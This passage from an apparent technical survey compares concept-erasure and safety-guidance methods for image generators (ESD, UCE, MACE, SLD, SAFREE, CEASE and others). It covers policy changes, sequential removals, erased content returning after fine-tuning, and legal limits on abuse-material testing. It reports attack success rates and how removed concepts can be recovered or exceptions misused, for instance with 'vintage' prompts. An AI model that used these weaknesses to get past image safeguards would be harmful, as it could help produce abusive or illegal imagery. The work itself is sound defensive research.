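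A developer's own policy can change even faster. Early in 2026, users had Grok, xAI's chatbot, make images of real women and children in bikinis. Two UK regulators announced investigations on 3 February, four weeks after the scandal began, according to Duckworth's *X Marks The Spot* (2026). X announced new limits on Grok's image tool after a backlash over sexualised deepfakes, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), which gives no details of the limits. A picture of an adult in an ordinary bikini reveals no intimate parts, so it would fall outside the EU ban. A service that wants to forbid such pictures has to set its own boundary, and a detector of exposed body parts won't identify which pictures cross it.

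### Adding a ban on tobacco

The work differs between methods. Suppose a picture service bans tobacco, and its staff write a list of 12 names, from "cigarette" to "hookah". They have to decide whether vapes count and what to do about "pipe", which can also refer to plumbing.

- With ESD, the names are enough to start training.
- With UCE, staff also choose an anchor for each name and perhaps 30 neighbours to preserve, such as candles, chimneys, incense and chalk.
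- With MACE, the generator makes eight pictures for each name, 96 in all, and a segmentation model outlines the tobacco in each one.
- With matched pairs, an image editor removes the cigarettes from 100 pictures of smokers, and someone checks that the hands still look normal.
- With a new detector, annotators label 10,000 pictures, of which 2,000 show tobacco. The other 8,000 include lookalikes such as lollipops.

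After a policy change, every method needs a strength setting or threshold, a set of test prompts and a way to judge the results. The team also has to check that the model still generates ordinary pictures properly and that earlier bans still work, since a new weight edit can interfere with an old one.

Suppose the service later extends the ban to vapes. Someone who edits by concept name adds a line for vapes and repeats the edit. For the detector, annotators have to recheck the 8,000 pictures they marked as allowed, because any of them might show a vape. If the service had instead allowed empty ashtrays, they would only have to recheck the 2,000 forbidden pictures. Widening a banned category tends to need more relabelling than narrowing it, because most pictures in a typical collection are allowed. Matched pairs can also go out of date. If the image editor had replaced some cigarettes with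 vapes, the "safe" half of those pairs would now break the policy.

### Allowing tobacco in historical scenes

The service then decides that tobacco may appear in historical scenes. It has to define "historical" before anyone can label examples. A soldier smoking in 1943 clearly qualifies, but an office party in 1999 or a modern actor dressed as Sherlock Holmes might not.

A formula-based edit such as UCE is badly suited to this exception, as a simplified calculation shows. Let the vector $t$ stand for tobacco and $h$ for a historical setting, and assume that a historical smoking scene is their sum, $t+h$. Take the original matrix to be one that leaves every vector unchanged. The new matrix $W$ should remove tobacco on its own, so $Wt=0$, and leave the historical smoking scene alone, so $W(t+h)=t+h$. A matrix acts on a sum by acting on each part, which gives

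$$Wh = W(t+h)-Wt = t+h .$$

The edit would add tobacco to every historical scene, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The team could also require historical scenes to stay as they were, $Wh=h$, but then $Wt=t$ and the edit no longer removes tobacco. Real text encodings aren't simple sums, so the vector for "cigarette" changes somewhat when "1943" is in the prompt. An edit could exploit that difference, but it has less room to do so when the difference is small.

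A more practical solution is a gate, meaning a rule or small classifier that decides for each prompt whether the tobacco edit should apply. The team could also train on matched pairs, pairing historical smoking scenes with themselves so that training leaves them unchanged, and modern ones with versions that have no cigarettes. A neural network can in principle learn such a conditional rule, but VisualErase, which trains on pairs of pictures, hasn't been tested on one. The table lists the work each kind of supervision requires, with illustrative quantities.

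| What the ban used | Write | Collect and label | Train | Tune and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words at run time, as in SLD | A definition of "historical" and a gate that drops the tobacco words | 200 prompts, marked historical or modern | Nothing, if the gate is a written rule | The gate's mistakes |
| Names or word lists, as in ESD and UCE | A definition and a gate that chooses between two models | 200 prompts, marked historical or modern | A second model with every ban except tobacco | The gate, and the remaining bans in the second model |
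| Generated images, as in MACE | A definition and a gate that chooses between two models | 200 prompts, marked historical or modern | A second model with every ban except tobacco | The gate, and the remaining bans in the second model |
| Matched pairs, as in VisualErase | A definition and instructions for choosing scenes | 100 historical smoking scenes, each paired with itself | The tobacco edit, again from the original weights | The strength, in modern and historical scenes separately |
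| A detector | A definition and new instructions for annotators | 2,000 tobacco pictures, relabelled by period | The detector | The threshold, and mistakes on costumes and old-looking photographs |

Whatever the method, testers should try prompts that misuse the exception, because users will soon discover that adding "vintage" to a request for a smoking teenager may produce the image.

Updating a detector after a policy change takes much less work if its labels record facts about the content. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate what a text contains from the judgement about whether it is harmful. They describe each text with 483 possible concepts, of which about ten apply on average, and fit a simple model of how each annotator turns concepts into a verdict. In one version, the model is a set of rules joined by AND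 and OR. These rules can't refer to the absence of a concept, so a rule about modern settings would need the concept "modern" because it couldn't use "not historical".

In that form, the tobacco policy changes from "tobacco" to "tobacco AND modern setting". If annotators had recorded both facts about all 10,000 pictures, a program could relabel them without anyone looking at them again. If they had recorded only "allowed" or "forbidden", three annotators would each have to judge the 2,000 tobacco pictures again, making 6,000 new judgements. The models matched the verdicts of language-model annotators more than 80% of the time, but the tests used text, and a period setting may be harder to recognise in a picture. Someone would also have to foresee that the setting might matter and have it recorded before any rule depended on it.

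Relabelling also produces disagreement among annotators. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes. An annotator may make a mistake, such as overlooking a small cigarette. The wording may be vague, as "historical" is. Or annotators may have different values, so that one considers a glamorous smoker harmful in any decade. More training helps with mistakes and clearer wording helps with vagueness, but a majority vote hides which problem the team has.

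Another option is to leave the generator alone and repair its pictures afterwards. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 27,253 examples in seven categories to train a multimodal model to do this. GPT-4o annotated the examples using written rules for each category. For the tobacco exception, the team would rewrite one rule, have GPT-4o annotate the affected examples again and retrain the repair model, while the generator would still be able to draw a cigarette.

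On a set of prompts that mostly sound harmful but aren't, SafeEditor had a false positive rate of 0.13%, compared with 16.75% for Latent Guard. But Zhang and colleagues counted a false positive for SafeEditor only when it still rejected a picture after three rounds of editing. If it needlessly took the cigar out of a portrait of Churchill and then accepted the result, this figure wouldn't include the mistake. A team whose policy has exceptions needs to count such edits.

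### Restoring what an edit removed

If the tobacco ban is a list of words that the system reads at run time, someone can lift it in seconds by deleting the words. A permanent edit is much harder to undo because it has overwritten the weights that connected the word with the picture. Many different original matrices can lead to the same edited one, so the original can't be recovered from the edited matrix alone.

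A model usually keeps some ability to generate a removed concept, as attacks such as UnlearnDiffAtk show, but a service can't expect customers to use attack prompts to get a picture of a cigarette. The service could train the concept back in, but it would need captioned pictures of tobacco, including the historical scenes it now wants to allow, so a team that chose a name-based method to avoid collecting pictures would have to collect them anyway.

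Keeping a copy of the original weights avoids this, but the copy lacks every other ban too. Suppose the service has also removed nudity, gore, self-harm and weapons. To lift only the tobacco ban, it has to redo the other four edits on the original. At the speeds given earlier, that would take just over four hours with ESD and about 40 hours with AdvUnlearn. UCE can make all four edits together in seconds if the team has kept its lists of targets, anchors and preserved concepts. In each case, somebody also has to test the four bans again, which may well take longer than the computation.

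Separate adapters make it simpler to remove the edit for one concept. With SPM, an operator can detach the tobacco adapter and leave the others in place. MACE merges its adapters into the weights, so a team using it should keep the unmerged adapters as well as the original model. With Pristine Models, reattaching the unsafe branch would bring back gore along with tobacco.

Other people can also undo a reversible edit. Anyone who obtains the original weights has a generator without the bans, and anyone who downloads a model with a detachable adapter can remove the adapter. This matters little for a tobacco ban on a service that keeps the model on its own servers. It matters more under the EU ban, which takes account of how a provider distributes its system and of misuse that needs no significant technical modification. Detaching an adapter is probably too small a change to count as significant.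 Providers could sensibly use permanent edits for content that the law forbids, and adapters or run-time rules for their own policies, which may change.

### Examples that nobody can simply collect

Tobacco pictures are easy to find and legal to keep, whereas child sexual abuse material is neither. Generating the examples doesn't avoid the law. A lawyer explains in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that UK law covers any image that appears to be a photograph, whether a camera or a computer made it. For this material, the law therefore rules out methods such as MACE and TICoE, which begin by generating pictures of the target.

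The same law prevents developers from testing their own safeguards. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that developers could be criminally liable for making child abuse images, even to test a model's safety. The UK government says they therefore can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that an intervention works. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection charity, rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

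In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*), who could assess a model before its release (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). The government's amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as child abuse imagery (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The arrangement depends on regulations and individual authorisation, so a developer can't declare itself a tester. The amendments provide a defence for testing and investigation, but that defence probably doesn't extend to building a training set.

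A separate offence covers AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to the UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the section on such image generators as not yet in force ("prospective"). The offence might affect any removal method that first teaches a component to produce the forbidden content, as Pristine Models do with their unsafe branch.

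The EU's ban on child abuse material makes an exception where a member state recognises a "without right" defence. According to the regulation's introduction, this defence includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and evaluation for compliance. A company that works in several member states therefore has to check the law in each one.

A change in the law can also make an existing dataset illegal. The UK's new pornography offences apply to images people already had before 6 November 2026, including realistic AI-generated ones. A developer with a folder of strangulation images for training a detector would need a defence for keeping it. PCB Byrne lists a legitimate reason for possession as a defence, but a company would want legal advice before relying on it. Deleting the folder is legally safer, but then nobody can retrain or recheck the detector on the same examples.

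Repeated exposure to legal material such as gore can still cause lasting distress to the people who label it. The three experts in Chen and colleagues' benchmark made a total of 24,045 judgements, and nearly half the pictures in such a set may be disturbing. Using a model as annotator, as SafeEditor does, spares people most of this work, but a person still has to check a sample and should probably concentrate on the difficult cases.

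For rare and new content, the problem is that few examples exist when a team needs them. The bikini trend on Grok combined two ordinary things, a garment and a photograph of a real person. No list of forbidden objects would have included either, and a detector trained on older pictures of people in bikinis would have learned to flag the garment rather than the combination.

### Can names or related concepts replace the examples?

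A developer may not need examples that are illegal to collect, since methods such as UCE need only words. If a service bans all nudity and sexual content, the team can also train and test an edit on lawful pictures of adults, and an edit that works well will prevent sexual pictures of children too. A broad ban is probably the best choice for a general-purpose service that doesn't need to offer nudity.

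It doesn't help a service that allows adult nudity. That service wants to keep pictures of children and pictures of naked adults while forbidding a combination of the two concepts. In the simplified model used for tobacco, if a matrix leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged, it also leaves their sum unchanged:

$$W(a+b)=Wa+Wb=a+b .$$

A more complex edit or a check on the finished image could treat the combination differently, but either would need some information about the combination, which separate names don't provide.

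Even when a policy bans a broad category, the edit may not remove everything in it. UCE missed much of the male nudity on the I2P prompts, which researchers found by generating images and counting those that showed it. A UK developer can't lawfully run the same test for child abuse material without authorisation. Success on adult nudity is useful indirect evidence, but an authorised tester would still have to confirm that the edit works on child abuse material.

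## Do earlier removals hold when new categories are added?

When a team removes categories one at a time from the same model, earlier removals mostly hold, but the model gets worse at generating everything else. In tests, many methods made Stable Diffusion lose most of its ability to draw permitted concepts within ten removals. Ordinary training after an edit is a greater threat to the removals, because it can bring back much of the removed content. Reapplying all the removals to the original weights at each policy change avoids much of the accumulated damage, and takes only seconds with a formula-based method.

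### One at a time or all together

Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ the concepts banned so far. Sequential editing starts from the last edited model, $\theta_{n-1}$, and trains it to remove $c_n$ alone. Simultaneous editing starts again from $\theta_0$ and removes all $n$ concepts together. Sequential editing needs less computation, but its training loss doesn't include the earlier concepts.

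A small matrix shows how this can go wrong. The original matrix leaves every vector unchanged, and the first target, $(1,0)$, should produce zero. The smallest change that achieves this sets the matrix's top-left entry to zero. The policy then adds the target $(0.6,0.8)$, which partly overlaps with the first. The smallest change to the current matrix that sends the new target to zero gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

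The new target now produces zero, but the old one produces $(0,-0.48)$, which is neither its original output nor its replacement. Solving for both targets together would have made both outputs zero. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* describes a similar failure in real models, which eventually generate noise instead of a generic person for some erased celebrities.

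### Measuring removal and retention

Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use three scores, each based on a classifier's verdict:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures, from prompts that name an erased concept, in which the classifier doesn't recognise that concept. It covers every concept erased so far.
- In-domain retention accuracy is the share of pictures of related concepts that the classifier still recognises, such as other painters' styles after the removal of one style.
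- Cross-domain retention accuracy is the same for unrelated concepts, such as cats and dogs after the removal of a style.

A model that produces only noise gets a perfect removal score, because noise contains nothing resembling a Van Gogh. Removal scores therefore mean little without retention scores. Measures of how much the pictures change can mislead in the same way. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* counts a larger distance from the original pictures as better removal, and RECE did best on this measure after its outputs had collapsed into noise.

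### Twelve removals in a row

Lee and colleagues removed 12 styles or 12 objects, one at a time in random order, from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 objects reliably. They measured retention by testing how well the model could still draw 12 other styles and eight other objects. Concept Ablation and Sculpting Memory, a method designed for removing several concepts, both did well on the first removal. As removals accumulated, removal stayed high but retention collapsed, and after 12 removals with Concept Ablation the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures. Removing the same concepts all at once did much less damage.

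The weights suggest why. With sequential editing, their distance from the original values kept growing, while with simultaneous editing it stayed almost constant however many concepts the team removed. This wasn't simply a matter of more training. When both approaches had used 2,100 steps to remove six concepts, the sequentially edited weights had still moved much further. Lee and colleagues relate this distance to the damage with a bound on how much the loss $L$ on retained concepts can change:

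$$|L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)| \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta_0)\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 ,$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves near the original weights. The bound comes from an approximation that is reliable only near those weights. It limits the damage from small movements but doesn't prove that every large movement is harmful.

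They tested four ways to limit the movement or direct it away from concepts worth keeping:

- A penalty on weight changes adds $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_{n-1}\rVert_p^p$ to the training loss. It measures change from the previous edited model, so many small movements can still add up.
- Selective fine-tuning multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much it matters for the removal, then updates only the weights with the highest scores.
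- Model merging removes each concept separately from the original model, keeps the largest weight changes from each edit and averages them.
- Gradient projection blocks changes that would affect neighbouring concepts. A language model lists the neighbours, and the method keeps those whose text vectors are close to the target's. With these vectors as the columns of $C$, it replaces each gradient $g$ with $g' = (I - C(C^TC)^{-1}C^T)\,g$. If the only neighbour lies along $(1,0)$, for example, a gradient of $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$.

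All four remedies improved retention. Of the three that do not account for meaning, merging had the best overall retention, but related concepts still degraded more than unrelated ones. Gradient projection protected related concepts best, and combining it with another remedy helped further. The team recommends starting with projection combined with selective fine-tuning. The same collapse occurred when they removed six celebrities in sequence and when they used ESD on the larger SDXL model, where merging worked better than projection.

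### Choosing a nearby replacement

George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, argue that a fixed anchor changes more than necessary. If "orange" replaces "apple" everywhere, a prompt for an Apple logo on a laptop also leads to an orange. Their method, LACU, is meant to make each edit smaller by choosing a replacement for each prompt, such as "a tech company logo" on the same laptop.

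For each concept, a language model writes 100 prompts that contain it and ten possible replacements for each prompt. To choose among them, LACU gives the current model the same noisy latents $z_k$ with both prompts and compares its noise predictions:

$$d(p_a,p_b)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\epsilon_{\hat\theta}(z_k,t_k,p_a)-\epsilon_{\hat\theta}(z_k,t_k,p_b)\rVert^2 .$$

The replacement with the smallest distance becomes the anchor for that prompt. LACU uses the same distance to find the ten closest concepts in a list of related concepts written by a language model.

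Training uses a frozen copy of the current model as a teacher. On prompts that contain the target, the new model learns to match the teacher's predictions for the replacements. On prompts for neighbouring concepts and on general prompts, it learns to match the teacher's existing behaviour, using pictures that the teacher generates. A penalty limits how much the weights change overall. Because the teacher has already been edited, any damage from earlier edits can carry over.

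George and colleagues removed ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5: Pikachu, Brad Pitt, golf balls, Van Gogh's style, apples, Spiderman, Lionel Messi, cartoon style, bananas and Mickey Mouse. They averaged the results over five random orders and used a vision-language model as the judge. The table gives scores after one, five and ten removals. DUGE is an earlier method for sequential removal.

| Method | Removal | Retention of related concepts | General retention |
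|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 99%, 94%, 97% | 69%, 6%, 3% | 83%, 3%, 2% |
| UCE | 99%, 86%, 96% | 65%, 30%, 8% | 39%, 26%, 5% |
| ESD-x | 99%, 93%, 96% | 55%, 29%, 9% | 77%, 28%, 8% |
| Concept Ablation | 95%, 89%, 90% | 73%, 58%, 34% | 84%, 64%, 34% |
| DUGE | 96%, 69%, 74% | 70%, 73%, 62% | 85%, 80%, 73% |
| Gradient projection | 99%, 86%, 83% | 68%, 69%, 61% | 85%, 78%, 71% |
| LACU | 99%, 89%, 90% | 84%, 80%, 72% | 89%, 87%, 87% |

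MACE was designed to remove up to 100 concepts at once, but that ability didn't carry over to ten separate edits. UCE's general retention was only 39% after a single removal, although in its developers' own tests it erased ten objects together without reducing accuracy on the others. The settings or the choice of concepts may therefore have put UCE at a disadvantage.

The methods that retained the most also removed less over time. Earlier targets may have partly returned, or later ones may have been harder to remove because training limited how much the model could change. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

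Both the replayed neighbours and the weight penalty contributed to LACU's results. After ten removals, retention of related concepts was 39% with the penalty alone, 61% with replay alone and 74% with both. Replacing the language model with templates and a ready-made list of related concepts gave 81% retention, though removal fell to 85%. The extra supervision can therefore be simple, but each removal takes about an hour on high-end hardware.

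Recalculating the anchors also helps when a policy bans something that an earlier edit used as a replacement. Suppose a service redirects "nudity" to "bikini" and later bans bikinis. With a fixed anchor, the old edit would keep redirecting "nudity" prompts to bikinis unless the new edit also changed what "bikini" produces. LACU chooses new replacements at each step, although somebody still has to exclude banned concepts from the candidates.

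### A hundred removals

Small errors add up across edits, which is easiest to see with formula-based edits. The change to a matrix for a single target is $\Delta_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^T$. For a prompt vector $c$, $\beta_i^Tc$ determines how strongly the edit acts and $\alpha_i$ gives the direction in which the output moves. If 100 edits each move an unrelated prompt's output by 0.02, the total shift is 2 when they all move it in the same direction and 0.2 when their directions are all perpendicular.

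*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* introduces CEASE, which applies two constraints to bring edits closer to the perpendicular case. It adds the shared anchor, such as "person", to the vectors that no edit may change, because any small error in "person" would affect all prompts about people. It then adds up all past edits and finds the main directions in which they have moved the outputs. If the past edits would substantially affect the current target, CEASE removes these directions from the new edit.

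Lee and colleagues had already found that edits with the same anchor change the weights in very similar ways, even for different targets. They suggest that a shared anchor could confine the changes to a smaller part of the model. But the analysis behind CEASE shows that similar changes also reinforce one another's errors.

The CEASE experiments removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one by one, and compared the results with 100 other celebrities. CEASE builds on SPEED, a formula-based method. The last column shows how well pictures match ordinary captions.

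| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 25.26 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.26 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.15 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 |

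Gradient projection worked reasonably well for 10 or 12 removals but failed completely at 100. The two research teams used different settings, so sequence length may not be the only reason, but good results on a short sequence don't guarantee good results on a long one. Protecting the anchor alone raised recognition of retained celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2%, which accounted for most of CEASE's advantage. Changing the order of the celebrities made little difference.

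CEASE needs only a name, an anchor and a fixed preserve list, and takes about 13 seconds per request. But on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder, the judge still recognised the erased celebrities in 34.2% of pictures. That failure rate may be acceptable for a celebrity's likeness but not for illegal content.

### When removed content comes back

Earlier removals can hold when new ones are added. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that none of six styles, removed one after another, reappeared during later removal requests, though the evidence is sample pictures.

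The evidence that old targets return is clearer when the target is a single training image. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, removed individual photographs and measured how closely the model could still reproduce the first one. With existing methods, the model's output sometimes became more similar to that photograph again as the model processed later removal requests.

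Their remedy records what each deletion changed. Before and after the deletion, they give the model the same noisy versions of the photograph and store the difference $d$ between its responses. During later training, they penalise movement back along $d$ but allow further movement in the same direction. If a response moved from 2 to 5 during the deletion, a later drop to 4 is penalised, while a rise to 6 isn't.

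The method keeps only a few records, chosen to represent the others. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it removed 98.61% of 48 memorised images, compared with 91.67% for the method it builds on. It hasn't been tested on whole categories. The records contain noisy copies of deleted images, and some could remain recognisable if the noise is light, so a team would need legal advice before storing such records for prohibited material.

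Ordinary fine-tuning can cause a much larger reversal. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited models on data not meant to restore those concepts. After ESD had removed 100 celebrities, a classifier recognised them in 14.4% of pictures. Further training on pictures of other celebrities raised this to 95.0%. The figure rose from 4.2% to 39.1% for MACE, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% for UCE.

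They ran the same test on self-harm, hate, violence and harassment together, using I2P prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that a classifier labelled inappropriate. EraseDiff and SHS are other methods that fine-tune the model to forget.

| Method | After removal | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| EraseDiff | 31.7% | 87.6% |
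| SHS | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| ESD | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| UCE | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| SalUn | 84.0% | 87.2% |

UCE and SalUn look stable partly because they had removed little. MACE removed the most and kept most of it out after later training, yet it was among the worst methods in George and colleagues' test of ten successive edits. Resistance to later training and resistance to further edits are evidently different properties, so a team needs to test both.

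Erased content can even appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it. After MACE erased cars and four other classes from a model and the model was trained further, it produced a car when prompted for an airplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw similar errors with ESD, UCE and SDD. The equivalent for violence would be an injured body in response to a harmless prompt, so tests of earlier removals should include ordinary prompts too.

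A mathematical analysis of a simplified linear model shows that a removed concept inevitably returns to some degree if fine-tuning changes the model in directions that overlap with those the edit suppressed. Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can therefore undo an edit. A team that plans to fine-tune its generator should do so before removing concepts, or repeat the removals and tests afterwards.

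### Overlapping unsafe categories

The three main studies of sequential concept removal didn't test nudity, violence or horror. This is probably a more serious limitation than the number of requests, because the concepts they did test, such as apples and Lionel Messi, have little in common, while gore, self-harm and violence all involve blood and injured bodies. Ten or 12 requests may be realistic for a content policy, which might add a few categories a year, although George and colleagues expect some deployed models to need hundreds or thousands of removals.

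Lee and colleagues found that retained styles degraded more the closer they were to the erased one. If unsafe categories behave similarly, each new removal of violent content would further damage similar but permitted content, such as surgery, boxing and stage make-up. The overlap between categories might also help, because removing gore could reinforce an earlier removal of self-harm. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger, and none of the three studies tested a newer architecture such as Flux.

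### Edit again or start afresh?

None of these remedies requires people to label new pictures, but each needs something extra for a new removal or something saved from earlier ones:

| Approach | Extra input for a new removal | What the team has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weight changes | None | The previous edited model |
| Selective fine-tuning | None | The current model |
| Model merging | None | The original model and a separate edit for each concept |
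| Gradient projection | Neighbouring concepts | The current model |
| LACU | Replacement prompts, neighbouring concepts and generated pictures | A frozen copy of the current model |
| CEASE | An anchor and a preserve list | The sum of past edits |
| Starting afresh | None | The original model and the supervision for every earlier ban |

With a method that needs training, starting again from the original weights takes more computation at each request. When Lee and colleagues stopped training at 99% removal, six sequential edits took 2,100 steps in total. Runs from the original weights took 300, 400, 800, 700, 1,300 and 2,100 steps for one to six concepts, so doing all six in turn would take 5,600 steps, less than three times as many. For a service that changes its policy a few times a year, the extra computation is probably worth it to keep the model in better condition, although the gap widens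 as the list grows.

With UCE and similar methods, removing all the categories in a single joint edit from the original weights takes negligible extra work. The main CEASE comparisons include only sequential edits, so they don't show whether CEASE does better than a joint edit. A joint edit also causes some damage, because adding targets makes it harder to protect everything on the preserve list.

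The type of supervision also affects how easy it is to start again from the original weights. UCE's lists fit in a small text file, while methods that learn from pictures need the old pictures, or the prompts and random seeds to regenerate them. A company that received only an edited model doesn't have those weights and can only edit further.

Model merging is a possible compromise for teams that have the original model but no longer have the old examples. The team edits the original weights separately for each ban, then averages the edits, leaving out any it no longer needs. However, when Lee and colleagues gradually moved the weights from the original towards an edited version, the target stayed fully visible for much of the way and then suddenly disappeared. Averaging many edits could weaken one of them below the threshold at which it works, so the team would have to test every old ban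 again after each merge.

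## How do training-free methods take on a new category?

The simplest training-free methods take on a new category when someone adds a few words to a list that the system reads during generation, and the change applies from the next image onwards. But researchers also describe methods as training-free when they need a collection of images to avoid, stored activations from inside the network, or thousands of generated pictures per category. Most of these methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and do extra computation for each image instead.

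### Negative prompts

Ordinary guidance compares the prediction for the user's prompt, $c$, with the prediction for an empty one. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one, as *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. With $n$ for the negative prompt, say "nudity", the guidance rule becomes

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)] .$$

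The image moves away from what "nudity" would produce. This takes no extra time, because the network still makes two predictions at each step. But it steers the image away from nudity for every prompt, including a request for a bowl of fruit. The same number, $w$, also sets both how closely the image follows the prompt and how strongly it avoids the negative text. If the user's prompt is just "nudity", the two predictions are identical and the bracket in the formula is zero, so the model still follows the prompt, but without the usual amplification.

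### Safe Latent Diffusion

SLD keeps ordinary guidance and subtracts a separate safety term. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the ordinary guided prediction and $h$ is the safety text, the rule in the notation of *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* is

$$\hat\epsilon^{\,safe}=\hat\epsilon-\gamma(z_t,c,h)\odot[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)] .$$

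The safety text is a list of words for the content to avoid. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, it was the shared list of 14 keywords. The scaling $\gamma$ has a separate value for each element of the latent and stays at zero unless the image is heading towards the unwanted content there. A threshold controls where and when the safety term acts, and a strength setting controls how much it changes the prediction. For example, if the bracket equals 0.4 everywhere, a $\gamma$ of 0 in the sky leaves the prediction there unchanged, and a $\gamma$ of 2 on a body lowers it by 0.8.

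To ban tobacco, an operator adds "tobacco" to the text listing banned content. But a single encoded text then has to represent everything on the list. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* argues that weak guidance from this mixed signal fails to remove the content, while strong guidance also suppresses harmless features.

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with P4D, a set of prompts that a program had optimised to get nudity past existing defences. The unedited model produced nudity for 98.7% of them. SLD's medium, strong and maximum presets lowered this to 93.4%, 86.1% and 74.2%. The same presets lowered the score on TIFA, which tests whether ordinary pictures contain what their captions describe, from 80.3 to 78.2, 76.6 and 72.0. Chen and colleagues had found SLD-Max among the methods most resistant to attack, so its resistance seems to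 depend heavily on the attack prompts and perhaps on the safety text.

### SAFREE

SAFREE mainly edits the prompt. It starts with a list of phrases for the category, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography" for nudity. Their encodings form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the matrix

$$P_C=C(C^TC)^{-1}C^T$$

extracts the part of any vector that lies in the space these phrases span. Adding a category means adding columns.

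SAFREE then looks for the tokens that link the prompt to that space. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the remaining token vectors into $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how far the average lies from the unsafe space:

$$d_i=\lVert(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\rVert .$$

If leaving out "naked" makes this distance larger, "naked" was pulling the prompt towards the unsafe space. SAFREE flags a token when the distance without it is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens. In a four-token prompt with distances 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 and 0.99, SAFREE flags the third token because its distance is about 5% above the average of the others. Because this rule compares tokens only with others in the same prompt, it can also flag a token in a harmless prompt.

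For each flagged token, SAFREE replaces the vector $p$ with

$$p_{proj}=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p .$$

The bracketed term removes the unsafe directions. $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space spanned by the shortened versions of the prompt, so that the new vector still resembles something from the same prompt. Yoon and colleagues compared this with blanking the flagged tokens. Blanking blocked more attacks from one collection, MMA-Diffusion (51.2% succeeded, compared with 59.7% under projection), but it made ordinary images slightly worse.

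An adaptive filter sets how many denoising steps use the edited prompt. The limit is

$$t'=10\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p_{proj})\big),$$

rounded to a whole number. The more the projection changes the prompt, the more steps use the edited version. With these settings the range is narrow, from 5 steps when the two vectors point the same way to 7 when they are perpendicular.

SAFREE's last component works during denoising. It computes the U-Net's features for the original and edited prompts and splits them into low and high frequencies. The low frequencies carry the overall layout, style and colour. SAFREE then weakens some of the edited prompt's low-frequency features. The paper's text describes these as the features that are weaker than under the original prompt, but its formula selects those that are stronger. The formula better fits the stated aim of toning down features that the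 edited prompt emphasises.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE cut the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.8% to 3.4%, but P4D attacks still succeeded 38.4% of the time and MMA-Diffusion attacks 58.5%. Against MACE, the same attacks succeeded 14.6% and 18.3% of the time, but MACE's images matched their prompts less closely, with a TIFA score of 71.1 compared with 79.0 for SAFREE. SAFREE looks like the better compromise for a hosted service where ordinary requests are the main concern, though it is a weak defence against deliberate attacks.

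### What goes with an unsafe direction

Projection removes everything that lies along a direction, including harmless meaning. Real prompt vectors have hundreds of coordinates without neat labels, but three labelled ones are enough to show the problem. Let them stand for sexual content, a person and a beach. "Nudity" involves both sexual content and a person, so its direction, scaled to length one, is $u=(0.8,0.6,0)$. The prompt "a nude swimmer on a beach" is $p=(1,1,1)$. Removing $u$ gives

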